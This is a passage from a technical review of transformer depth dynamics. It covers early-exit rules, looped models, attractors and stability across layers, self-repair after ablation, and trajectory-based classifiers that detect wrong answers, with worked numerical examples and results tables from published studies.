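CALM also tested stopping when the cosine similarity between successive states was high. Under the same two limits, this rule used 8.00 and 7.97 layers, so it saved almost nothing. On several tasks it often did worse than giving every token the same number of layers. Lioubashevski and colleagues propose stopping instead when their classifier indicates that the model has settled on the top token and begun determining the second-ranked one. They report that this balances speed and quality better than either confidence or state similarity.

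### Why a small step can change the answer

Suppose a state has two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the model gives token A a logit of $10y$ and token B a logit of $-10y$. (The example leaves out normalization.) A layer moves the state from (10, 0.1) to (10, -0.1). The step is only 2% of the state's length, and the cosine between the two states is 0.9998, but the probability of A falls from 88% to 12%. A step from (10, 0.1) to (20, 0.1) is 50 times as long and leaves both probabilities unchanged.

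A safe rule would have to combine the size of the movement with the lead of the top token. Let $m$ be A's lead over B in logits, $u_A$ and $u_B$ their unembedding vectors, and $D$ the total distance the state still has to move. B cannot overtake A if

$$D < \frac{m}{\lVert u_A - u_B \rVert}$$

At the start of the example, $m$ is 2 and the distance between the vectors is 20, so the limit is 0.1. The step of 0.2 exceeds it.

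The length of the last step alone doesn't determine the remaining distance $D$. If every later step is at most $q$ times as long as the one before, with $q$ below 1, then $D$ is at most $q/(1-q)$ times the length of the last step. This bound equals the length of the last step for $q = 0.5$ and nine times that length for $q = 0.9$. A looped model that contracts may have such a $q$. In an ordinary transformer, the next layer can move the state towards a different target, so an exit rule has to rely on how the layers behaved on similar texts.

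### Using the skipped layers as a check

*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) followed one coding prompt through Llama 1 7B, which has 32 layers. A token needed 23.45 layers on average, so even a perfect exit rule that required no computation itself could have saved only about 26% of the computation. One token, "range", was the top prediction as early as layer 7, lost its place between layers 22 and 26, and then returned, so a later exit could have been wrong even though an exit at layer 7 would have been right.

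LayerSkip randomly skips layers during training, the later ones more often, and adds a loss for predictions from earlier layers. During generation, the first layers draft several tokens one after another, and the remaining layers check them all at once. The model keeps the drafted tokens before the first disagreement and replaces the token where it occurs. A wrong early prediction therefore slows generation instead of reducing accuracy. The check also computes the missing keys and values, so the model doesn't need to copy states to the later layers.

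This made generation 1.34 to 2.16 times faster, depending on the model and task. But the modified training can reduce the full model's accuracy. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama 2 7B fell from 46.0% to 43.1% and Llama 3 8B from 66.5% to 60.5%. Before the modification, predictions read from the middle layer were also worse in Llama 3, with a perplexity on Wikipedia of about 110,000, compared with 1,900 for Llama 2 7B. Elhoushi and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's longer pretraining is the reason.

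### How much can newer models skip?

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested models from 2023 to 2025 without training them for early exit. Their oracle compares each layer's logits with the final ones and stops when the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. For each model, they looked for the threshold that skipped the most layers while reducing accuracy by no more than five percentage points:

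| Model | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, but another rule could do better. Logits of (10, 9.9) and (9.9, 10) have a cosine similarity above 0.9999 but different top tokens. Two layers can also have the same top token while their logits for thousands of irrelevant tokens differ. A threshold high enough to prevent exits with the wrong top token delays many exits that would have been safe. CALM's oracle compares only the top tokens, so it avoids both problems.

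The experiment also leaves out models with trained exits, so its results don't show how LayerSkip compares with newer methods such as SpecEE (2025). They do show that an unmodified model benefits little from this kind of rule.

The decline across generations is less regular than the title suggests. GPT-OSS 20B, from 2025, skipped more layers than Llama 2, even though it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Wei and colleagues conclude that such models are generally less suited to early exit. Their evidence from training is more direct. In Pythia 12B, the middle layers' predictions became less similar to the final predictions as pretraining went on, and an instruction-tuned Qwen 3 4B reached its final logits at a later layer than the base model.

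Even so, the middle layers may still contain the answer. Wei and colleagues read every layer with the logit lens, which can miss an answer that a trained readout might find.

### Stopping a loop

Missing keys and values are easier to handle in a looped model. If a token has nearly settled, the keys and values from its last completed pass can replace the missing ones, as with the smaller cache of Huang and colleagues.

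In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a 12-layer model of GPT-2 size that loops separately over layer 4, layers 5 and 6 together, and layer 7. Within a loop, the steps shrank quickly, usually over 5 to 10 passes. The move from one loop to the next was much larger than the average step within a loop.

The size of that contrast depends on the number of passes. For example, steps of 8, 4, 2 and 1 average 3.75. Four more passes, each half as long as the last, reduce the average to about 2, so the same move to the next loop looks almost twice as large relative to the average.

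Pappone and colleagues propose stopping a loop when its update barely changes from one pass to the next. If $\Delta_k$ is the update at pass $k$, the condition is

$$\lVert \Delta_k - \Delta_{k-1} \rVert < \tau$$

for two passes in a row. Raising $\tau$ from 0.00001 to 0.01 reduced the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds, with almost no change in perplexity. Geiping and colleagues' rule, which compares the predicted probabilities after successive passes, preserved quality too but was slower, because it has to decode the state each time. A rule that used only the length of the latest step, $\lVert \Delta_k \rVert$, lost quality once $\tau$ exceeded 0.001.

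But using the same $\tau$ doesn't make the last comparison fair. In later checkpoints, the cosine between successive updates was about 0.5 to 0.65. If the cosine is 0.6 and each step is half as long as the one before, the left side of the condition is 1.6 times the length of the latest step. The new rule therefore stops later at the same $\tau$, even without the requirement of two passes in a row. A comparison at equal time per token would show whether the new rule is better.

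The new rule can also stop a slider, a state that keeps moving in one direction, because the difference between updates is zero when the steps are equal. Stopping too early may do limited harm in this model, because the layers after the loop still run and can change the prediction.

### Do learned gates choose good exits?

A learned halting unit, or gate, can perform poorly because it exits at the wrong pass or because the states available to it are poor. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) aims to separate these two causes. In *PonderNet*-style training, the gate's exit probabilities also weight the loss at each pass. If the gate assigns pass 2 a low probability, training does little to improve the prediction there, so the gate affects the trajectory as well as where it stops.

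Popescu and colleagues trained looped models with up to six passes on arithmetic expressions modulo 23. Some models had learned gates. In others, the loss weights were fixed in advance, with the most weight on the first pass, and a simple rule chose the exit after training. The table gives the average number of passes needed to reach a given accuracy:

| Loss weights | Exit rule | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy |
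|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Same pass for every input | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| Fixed | Lead of the top logit | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| From a linear gate | Gate | 2.80 | Not reached |
| From a two-layer gate | Gate | 3.58 | Not reached |

At 95% accuracy, the gates needed more passes than a fixed-weight model that stopped every input at the same pass. Choosing a separate exit for each input therefore mattered less than having good states to exit from.

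Two controls support this explanation. First, the researchers forced every input to exit at each pass in turn, so the exit rule played no part, and the models with fixed weights made better early predictions. Second, they froze the trained models and fitted new gates to them, which worked well on a model trained with fixed weights but not on one trained together with a gate. The gates could therefore choose good exits when the trajectory contained them.

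All methods reached about 99% accuracy on a simpler task, determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Confidence rules again averaged fewer passes, 1.24 to 1.30 compared with 1.42 to 2.37 for the gates.

Ouro partly separates the two roles. After training the gate and the model together, its developers froze the model and trained the gate alone to predict whether another pass would reduce the loss. Popescu and colleagues compared this gate with simple rules on Ouro 1.4B and 2.6B, using six multiple-choice benchmarks. The best simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons and used fewer passes in seven. It did both in three, while the gate did both in two. Neither approach has a clear advantage, because most accuracy differences were below one percentage point and the researchers chose the simple rule separately for each comparison.

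Stopping early made Ouro 1.4B faster but slightly less accurate on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With all four passes, the model answered 84.0% correctly. With an exit gate, it averaged 2.53 passes, ran 1.58 times as fast and scored 82.4%. With a rule based on the top logit's lead, it averaged 2.98 passes, ran 1.34 times as fast and scored 82.8%. These results may not carry over to long generated answers, where early exits also affect the keys and values that later tokens use.

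### Does halting follow difficulty?

In the arithmetic experiments, the learned gates assigned later exits to longer expressions, but this wasn't enough for good performance because the later states were not always accurate.

The models with fixed weights also took longer to become confident about longer expressions. When all passes had equal weight, the rank correlation between the number of operations and the model's uncertainty was 1.00. This probably reflects averages over groups of expressions, so uncertainty may still be unreliable for individual ones. The correlation with the size of the state's movement was only 0.35 and varied widely between training runs.

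The pattern continued for expressions with more than the ten operations used in training. The models stayed uncertain for more passes, and their states tended to keep moving for longer. Popescu and colleagues say that this is not a test of length generalization and that accuracy may fall on such inputs. A useful exit rule for longer problems would need a reliable signal to continue and a model that makes progress when it does. These experiments provide some evidence of a reliable signal but don't establish whether the model makes progress with the extra passes.

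### Exiting before the state has settled

Ouro's state keeps drifting, yet stopping after two or three passes usually preserves the answer, so early exit doesn't require an attractor. For example, a state that starts at 1 and grows by 3 at every pass never converges, but if any positive value means "yes" and "yes" is correct, it gives the right answer at every exit.

In one of the arithmetic models with fixed weights, a confidence rule stopped computation after 1.26 of six passes on average, and the model got every answer right. A rule that stopped computation once the state was no longer changing used 5.80 passes and was no more accurate. Its extra checks made it slower than running all six passes without a rule.

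An exit rule that works on typical tokens may still fail on long answers. If it changes 1% of tokens, independently of one another, only 37% of 100-token answers remain unchanged. This may be one reason exits harm open-ended answers more than multiple-choice ones. When Elhoushi and colleagues stopped the original Llama 2 13B halfway through its layers, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell only from 55.2% to 49.2%. Its score on NaturalQuestions, where the model must write the answer itself, fell from 31.5% to 0.6%.

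## Do fixed points and attractors mean anything when every layer is a different map?

An attractor is a property of a single map applied indefinitely, but an ordinary transformer applies a few dozen different maps once each and then stops. Additional layers could keep the final state fixed or move it elsewhere, and both possibilities are equally compatible with the original model.

The classical terms could still be useful if the stability of single layers carried over to the whole stack, but it doesn't.

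### Stable layers can form an unstable stack

Take the earlier matrix $M$ and its mirror image $N$:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each matrix has only the eigenvalue 0.5 and leaves the zero vector unchanged, so zero is a stable fixed point of both. Thirty-two applications of $M$ shrink the vector (0, 1) to a length of about 0.00000003. But applying $M$ and then $N$ gives

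$$NM = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 4.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has an eigenvalue of about 4.49. If 32 layers alternate between $M$ and $N$, the same vector grows to a length of about 26 billion. $M$ adds twice the second coordinate to the first, and $N$ adds twice the first coordinate to the second, so each layer amplifies what the previous one produced.

Layers that would each be unstable if repeated can also be stable in combination. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and divides the second by 10, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has an eigenvalue of 2, so repeating either one would be unstable, but together they shrink both coordinates to a fifth of their original values. The single-layer eigenvalues that Fernando and Guitchounts measured therefore aren't enough to determine whether a real stack is stable.

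In the earlier toy rule with an alternating target, every step contracted but the fixed point kept moving. With $M$ and $N$, the fixed point stays in place but the contraction fails. A real stack can have both problems at once.

### What can replace an attractor?

| Concept | What researchers must measure | Does a finite stack allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction over a stated range of layers | Whether the distance between any two states in a stated region shrinks by at least a fixed factor | Yes |
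| Finite-time Lyapunov exponent | How much the most amplified small disturbance grows over a stated number of layers | Yes |
| Pullback attractor | Where states are at layer $n$ if they started earlier and earlier | Only approximately |

To test for contraction, researchers can run two states through the same layers with the same context and compare the distance between them before and after. They have to state which states they tried, because layers may shrink small differences but not large ones. They also have to measure distance in the same way at every layer. If the first coordinate counted only a tenth as much, $M$ would contract, with a maximum stretch of 0.61, but $N$ could stretch a vector about 20-fold. No single measure of distance makes both matrices contract, because their product would then contract too, and it does not.

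The finite-time Lyapunov exponent detects the problem directly. It is 0.75 per layer at any depth for the alternating stack, but for $M$ alone it turns negative within five layers.

Pullback attractors are the mathematical counterpart of attractors for systems whose rule changes. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) defines them for recurrent networks that receive a sequence of inputs. A pullback attractor is a sequence of sets $A_n$, one for every step $n$ of a history without beginning or end. The rule $F_n$ takes $A_n$ exactly onto $A_{n+1}$, and for every bounded set $B$ of starting states,

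$$\mathrm{dist}\big(F_{n-1} \circ \cdots \circ F_{n-k}(B),\; A_n\big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } k \to \infty$$

Here dist is the largest distance from any state in the first set to the nearest state in $A_n$. Time $n$ stays fixed while the starting time moves further into the past.

In the toy rule that moves $h$ halfway to a target $a_l$ at each step, the starting value loses half its weight every time. If the process began long enough ago, only the targets matter:

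$$A_n = \left\{ \tfrac{1}{2}a_{n-1} + \tfrac{1}{4}a_{n-2} + \tfrac{1}{8}a_{n-3} + \dots \right\}$$

When the targets alternate between 1 and -1, the pullback attractor contains 1/3 at one step and -1/3 at the next. The state never settles on one value, but the attractor describes its long-run path exactly.

But $A_n$ depends only on past targets. *Asymptotic behaviour of dynamical systems with plastic self-organising vector fields* (2018) warns that a pullback attractor reflects a system's history and can't be expected to reveal much about its future. Even a stack of layers that followed one closely could reverse its prediction in the last layer. The same paper proves that a pullback attractor exists if there is a suitable bounded region that all trajectories enter and never leave. Residual-stream vectors often keep growing with depth, so it isn't obvious that a transformer has such a region.

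A stack of 32 layers also has no distant past. The closest available test is to start many different states at the first layer and measure how far apart they are at layer $n$. This again tests for contraction. If each layer kept 95% of the difference between two states, 19% of it would remain after 32 layers.

We also have reason not to expect the layers to erase all differences between starting states. An ordinary transformer, like a loop without input injection, receives the text only through its starting state. If its layers drew all starting states onto a single path, it would give the same output for every text.

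An attractor can also be larger than a single path. *On the dimension of pullback attractors in recurrent neural networks* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the pullback attractor for all possible input sequences contains an open set, which has as many dimensions as the state space. Finding an attractor therefore would not imply that the states lie in few dimensions.

### Which concepts have evidence behind them?

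Farid marks every entry in his list of fifteen concepts as proved, measured or conjectured. Nine concepts have an entry for depth, and all nine entries are marked as proved or measured. The six without a study over depth are limit cycles (isolated repeating orbits), period doubling, fractal boundaries, saddles and their "ghosts", phase transitions, and noise-driven escape.

Some of these gaps are unsurprising. Farid points out that a stack with few layers has no long-time limit in which a phase transition could be sharp, and a forward pass normally has no noise to drive an escape. Looped models could fill the gap for limit cycles, since some tokens in Huginn follow orbits. Farid proposes tracking hidden states over many passes to test whether such orbits play any role in the model's computation.

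"Proved" means proved for a model of the system, which can be much simpler than a trained transformer. The entry for fixed points, for example, cites theorems in which attention, acting for long enough, draws all tokens into a cluster. Farid tested this on GPT-2 with 20 prompts, using the length of the average token direction:

$$\rho_l = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_l^{(i)}}{\lVert h_l^{(i)} \rVert} \right\rVert$$

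Here $h_l^{(i)}$ is the vector of token $i$ after $l$ layers. The value is 1 if all $n$ vectors point in the same direction and 0 if their directions cancel. With random weights, the value rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the twelve layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, so the layers did not draw the tokens together. The simplified model leaves out the MLP blocks and the learned attention matrices, and it has no last layer.

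The same entry also cites a measurement showing that a few extremely large activations are nearly the same for every input. This suggests that the layers do not change these values, but not that they would restore them after a perturbation, so it is not evidence of attraction.

A theorem about temporary states is more relevant to a short stack. Geshkovski and colleagues proved in 2024 that tokens in an idealized attention model can stay in several clusters for an exponentially long time before merging. A finite stack could therefore end while the clusters still look permanent.

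### Replacing twelve layers with two or three

The language of attractors would fit better if a stack of layers consisted of a few rules that each acted several times in a row. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) propose this for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They took the 12-layer version of DINOv2, a widely used image model, and grouped neighbouring layers with similar states. They replaced each group with one new block, applied as many times as the group had layers, and trained the blocks to reproduce the original state after every layer, not just the final output.

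To compare the models, they trained simple linear readouts for three tasks:

| Model | ImageNet classification (accuracy) | Segmentation (overlap score) | Depth estimation (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 repeated blocks | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| 3 repeated blocks | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| 4 repeated blocks | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| Original model | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |
| Smaller DINOv2 model | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |

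Three blocks retained 98% of the original's classification accuracy. On the other two tasks, every version with repeated blocks did worse than the smaller DINOv2 model.

The copies would not support the hypothesis if they worked just as well with randomly chosen groups or for an untrained model. The comparison with random groups favours the hypothesis. In a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, groups based on similarity often beat random ones by more than one standard deviation. In DINOv2, swapping layers within a group preserved accuracy, while swapping them between groups destroyed it. But the copies reconstructed untrained transformers better than trained ones, which does not favour the hypothesis. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the structure comes partly from the architecture and partly from training.

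Even within a group, the copy does not apply exactly the same rule each time, because each block also receives a learned vector that marks which layer it is imitating. Adding this vector raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2% during development.

A copy can also match every state of the original and still differ from it in stability, as the halfway rule and the fixed additions do. To apply a conclusion about the copy's stability to the original, researchers would have to disturb both and compare their responses.

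### Do directions converge?

Jacobs and colleagues also report that the states approach "angular attractors". Because the vectors keep growing, they scaled each one to length 1 and compared its direction with the final direction. The similarity rose towards 1 in an S-shaped curve, but any curve measured this way ends at 1, because the last comparison is between the final direction and itself.

Their disturbance test is more informative. After a small disturbance, the average direction bent back towards its undisturbed path. However, scaling changes how distance is measured from layer to layer. Suppose a disturbance keeps a length of 1 and stays at right angles to a state that grows from length 10 to 100. It turns the state by 5.7 degrees at first and 0.57 degrees at the end, although no layer has corrected anything. Later layers that normalize their input respond less to the disturbance,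 but they also respond less to any useful information added at the same time.

The timing of the disturbance could distinguish correction from dilution. According to the paper's main text, disturbing a patch token later had less effect on its final direction, though a figure caption can be read the other way. Under contraction, a later disturbance should have more effect, because fewer layers remain to shrink it. Dilution fits better, since the same disturbance turns a longer vector less. The class token, which summarizes the image, became more sensitive late in the stack and also turned most sharply there.

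### One linear operator for the whole stack

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, require no retraining. They fit a single matrix $A$ to the transitions between all layers:

$$h_{l+1} \approx A\,h_l \quad \text{for every } l$$

They fitted one matrix for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, using 100 prompts per subject. In Qwen2.5 3B, which has 36 layers, the average error was 18% of the next state's length. They report that the matrix explains none of the variance in the first transition, about 99% in the interior layers, and 73% in the last transition. They conclude that the interior is nearly linear.

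The result would be null if the matrix predicted no better than assuming that nothing changes. On five subjects, the matrix had an error of 19.0%, compared with 24.5% for the no-change assumption. The no-change error is the size of a layer's update relative to the next state, so the matrix leaves about 78% of the update's length unexplained. This estimate is rough because both errors are averages over layers. The explained variance is 1 minus the squared error, so the no-change prediction would score about 94%.

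Part of the improvement may come only from the states growing longer. If every state were 10% longer than the last, multiplying by 1.1 would beat the no-change prediction even if the direction changed unpredictably. A nonlinear method had an error of at least 64%, which is worse than assuming no change, so its failure isn't evidence that the layers are linear.

A good fit also wouldn't show that the layers are similar unless the shared matrix predicted nearly as well as a separate matrix for each layer. A shared matrix can even give the wrong stability. In the earlier example, two layers each double a different coordinate and divide the other by 10. If the states are spread evenly in all directions, the best shared matrix is the average of the two, which multiplies both coordinates by 1.05. This suggests slow growth, but applying both layers in sequence shrinks every state to a fifth of its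 size.

Each prediction in this test starts from the true previous state, so errors can't accumulate. Jacobs and colleagues found that this makes a large difference. When they trained their three blocks only to predict the next state from the true one, the complete model scored 3.9% on ImageNet. Farid suggests a harder test for linear operators, predicting the effect of an intervention several layers later. Kayal and Dashti did not intervene on the models and describe their evidence as correlational.

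### Turning an ordinary model into a loop

Researchers can also take layers from an ordinary language model and train them to work as a loop. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with TinyLlama, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2, each with about a billion parameters. Of TinyLlama's 22 layers, they kept the first four as opening layers, removed the next six, looped the next eight and kept the last four as closing layers. They also added a matrix for input injection.

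The conversion needed tens of billions of tokens of further training. The researchers either trained the model directly on 26 billion tokens of mixed web, instruction and maths data, or first gave it 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text to recover from the surgery. They also trained the original TinyLlama on the same data:

| Further training | Model | ARC-Easy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 billion tokens | Looped, 32 passes | 52.7% | 52.0% |
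| 26 billion tokens | Ordinary | 61.2% | 46.2% |
| 52 billion tokens | Looped, 32 passes | 65.2% | 51.2% |
| 52 billion tokens | Ordinary | 62.5% | 45.2% |

Without the recovery phase, the looped model was much worse at the science questions in ARC-Easy. The full 52 billion tokens are less than 2% of the 3 trillion TinyLlama originally trained on. With 32 passes, the looped model applies 264 layers to each token, compared with 22 in the ordinary one, so its better GSM8K score requires much more computation per token.

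The loop benefited from both extra passes and pretrained layers, and the absence of either benefit would have been a null result. The model with the recovery phase scored 26.5% on GSM8K with one pass and 51.2% with 32. In a separate comparison over about 120 billion tokens, a loop made from Llama's layers reached a consistently lower loss than one with random weights. McLeish and colleagues extrapolated the two loss curves and estimate that the curves would not meet before about 950 billion tokens.

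This advantage shows that pretrained layers are a good starting point for a loop, but not that they already acted like a loop. They contain knowledge of language, which would help in many other designs. Before further training, the loop made from Llama's layers had a higher loss than the one with random weights. However, building that loop also involved removing layers and adding an untrained matrix, so repetition may not be the main cause of the higher loss.

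Looping also changes the input to the first looped layer. In the original TinyLlama, that layer received states from the layer just before it, but after the conversion it also has to process states that have already passed through all eight looped layers. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) treats this re-entry as a central problem of converting a pretrained model.

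A converted model can have real fixed points after training, as Blayney and colleagues found for the converted Llama. But most of their randomly initialized loops with input injection also settled, so the fixed points may come from the new design and are not evidence that the original Llama was already moving towards them.

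## Does the dynamical view explain anything that circuit analysis misses?

A language model often recovers when researchers remove one of its parts. In the dynamical account of this self-repair, later layers pull the disturbed trajectory back towards its original path. Researchers doing circuit analysis instead look for the particular attention heads and MLP neurons that make up for the loss.

### Recovery after damage

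In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied recovery in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each attention layer's contribution to the logit of the model's top token in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to that logit. The total effect is how far the logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let the later layers run on the changed input.

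For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of information. When the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more, while other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less.

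In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. They were also predictable. At layer 23, a linear relationship with the direct effect explained 92% of their variance. But the slope was below 1 at every layer past layer 13, so recovery was incomplete on average. Earlier researchers had suspected that recovery came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, but this model was trained without dropout and still recovered.

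In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several models, including Pythia 1B, and ran the models on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. For many heads in later layers, the models showed such repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and the correct token's logit rose after the removal.

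### Which parts do the repair?

Some of the repair needs no response from later layers. Before the model calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scale $S$, which is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the vector, so the scale falls to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. If $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect and no later block responds, the logit changes by

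$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is -0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Normalization offsets 58% of the drop, even though every other component's output is unchanged.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that when a head is removed, normalization makes up for around 30% of its direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough. Elsewhere they call it 30% of the self-repair, which is a smaller amount if the repair is incomplete. They also capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100, which can inflate the average. For example, if half the tokens were at -60% and half at 60%, the true average would be zero but the capped average would be 30%. The effect is still real, because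 the model also partly repaired the loss of heads in the last layer of Pythia 1B, where no later attention or MLP block could have done it.

Erasure is another source of repair. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron no longer has anything to cancel. Rushing and Nanda removed one head from Llama 7B and looked at the tokens where it had mattered most. On more than 40% of them, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP block made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

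The neurons differed from text to text. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Picking the most helpful neurons after the fact also exaggerates their importance. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change their contributions slightly, and that these changes largely cancel out.

### Does the trajectory return?

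Erasure fits the dynamical account well. A neuron that subtracts 70% of whatever arrives in one direction also shrinks any disturbance in that direction to 30% of its size. The layer therefore contracts along that direction on every text, and repair after damage is a side effect. This could explain why a model can recover from a kind of damage that never occurs in normal use, which McGrath and colleagues find surprising.

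When a vector is removed from the residual stream, normalization scales up what remains before the model reads it out, but doesn't restore the missing vector. A backup head may also raise the same logit by writing a different vector.

Both studies measured recovery in a logit, so neither shows how close the full state came to its original value. Suppose the damage changes a state by (1, 3), and the logit depends only on the first coordinate. If later layers reduce the change to (0.3, 3), the logit has recovered by 70%, but the distance from the original state has shrunk by only about 5%.

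*Momentum Attention* (2026) explains the recovery by analogy with physical systems that conserve the volume of a set of states as it moves. It compares this to a fluid whose total flow stays the same whichever pipe it takes. But conservation of volume doesn't imply recovery. A layer that doubles one coordinate and halves another preserves volume, yet it doubles any disturbance to the first coordinate. If the total flow did stay the same, we would expect full recovery instead of 70%. The analogy also doesn't identify which head takes over.

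Rushing and Nanda discuss a more specific hypothesis, iterative inference, in which many components can do the same job and each acts only if the job still needs doing. As evidence, they added three times a head's own output to its input. One head in GPT-2 Medium then contributed less, as the hypothesis would predict if the head responds to the added output as a sign that the job is done. A model built from such heads would recover from the loss of any one of them. However, they report anecdotally that the model does not seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or of heads that attend to the previous token, so the hypothesis may hold only for some tasks.

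### Does motion carry information that single states lack?

A second possible advantage of the dynamical view is that the path through the layers might show whether an answer is right when a single state does not. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on questions and candidate answers from nine benchmarks covering science, common sense, reading comprehension and story endings.

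The first measures tested were chosen in advance and included speed, acceleration, curvature and path length. On four benchmarks, none consistently matched the accuracy of the model's own answers, even when the correct answers were used to choose the best rule for each measure. Speed did best, but the results were less consistent in Qwen 2.5 14B.

They then trained an LSTM, a small recurrent network, on the differences between successive layers' states at every token. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier on one state, from the middle layer at the answer's last token. They also trained the same LSTM on the states themselves for three of the benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy on the benchmarks that each classifier had not seen in training:

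| Training benchmark | Linear classifier, one state | LSTM, differences | LSTM, states |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5% | 79.3% | 83.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1% | 76.8% | 69.9% |

The LSTM trained on differences transferred better than the linear classifier for all eight training benchmarks, including five not in the table. On average across the benchmarks, it beat the model's own accuracy with worked examples in the prompt for only three of the eight, although the paper says it does so consistently.

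The last column weakens the case for motion, because the LSTM did better with states than with differences in two of the three comparisons. Much of its advantage over the linear classifier may therefore come from seeing every layer and token. Differences helped after training on OpenBookQA, whose prompts contain a factual statement. Damirchi and colleagues suspect that the wording of these statements misled the LSTM trained on states.

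The two sequences also contain almost the same information. Subtracting successive states gives the differences, and adding the differences to the starting state recovers the other states. The two sequences differ in how easily a small network can learn from them.

To test whether the order of the steps matters, the researchers trained a network that received the same differences as the LSTM but ignored their order. Its accuracy on unseen benchmarks was about 73%, compared with 76–79% for the LSTM. But this network also had no labels showing which layer each difference came from. A fair control would include those labels, since they might be enough to close the gap.

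Classifiers trained to detect toxic text were also tested on implicit hate speech from another dataset. With Llama, the LSTM trained on differences reached 84.2%, the LSTM trained on states reached 82.0%, and the linear classifier reached 79.6%. Training on differences worked better than training on states for three of the four models tested.

### What motion leaves out

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* argues that a step is ambiguous without the state it starts from. If the target is 2, adding 1 moves a state at 0 closer but a state at 2 further away. The paper therefore gives the classifier the state's direction at six layers and its rough location, as one of 128 regions, along with the differences.

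Researchers at the same institute as Damirchi wrote the paper, and they retested the earlier method. They counted a question as correct only if the right answer scored higher than every wrong one. These are averages over eight reasoning benchmarks and three training sets:

| Model | Linear classifier, one state | Differences only | Differences and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
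| Qwen 2.5 14B | 68.8% | 68.6% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 74.1% | 71.6% | 82.2% |

In the larger models, motion alone was no better than a single state. Adding state information gave a much larger gain, which extra capacity doesn't explain. In a test on Llama, a version that used only differences and had 25.7 million parameters was still about ten points behind the combined version with 5.1 million. A regression could recover almost none of the answer's wording from the added summaries, which suggests that they didn't simply pass it on.

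Motion still contributed some information. When the researchers tested each source separately, the state's direction scored higher than motion on three of four datasets, with 73.2% against 59.4% on ARC-Challenge. On VitaminC, which tests whether evidence supports a claim, motion scored higher, with 60.3% against 53.1%. Motion also gave the right answer to 281 VitaminC questions that both summaries of the state got wrong.

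Simple rules about speed fail partly because the usefulness of speed depends on the training data. In another control, scaling every difference to length 1, which removes speed, reduced accuracy from 64.9% to 53.7% after training on ARC-Challenge but had almost no effect after training on ARC-Easy (71.7% and 71.6%).

Both papers show that a classifier can detect wrong answers from a model's internal states, but not that the model uses the same signal. Neither identifies the components that cause an error.

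### Predictions that researchers checked

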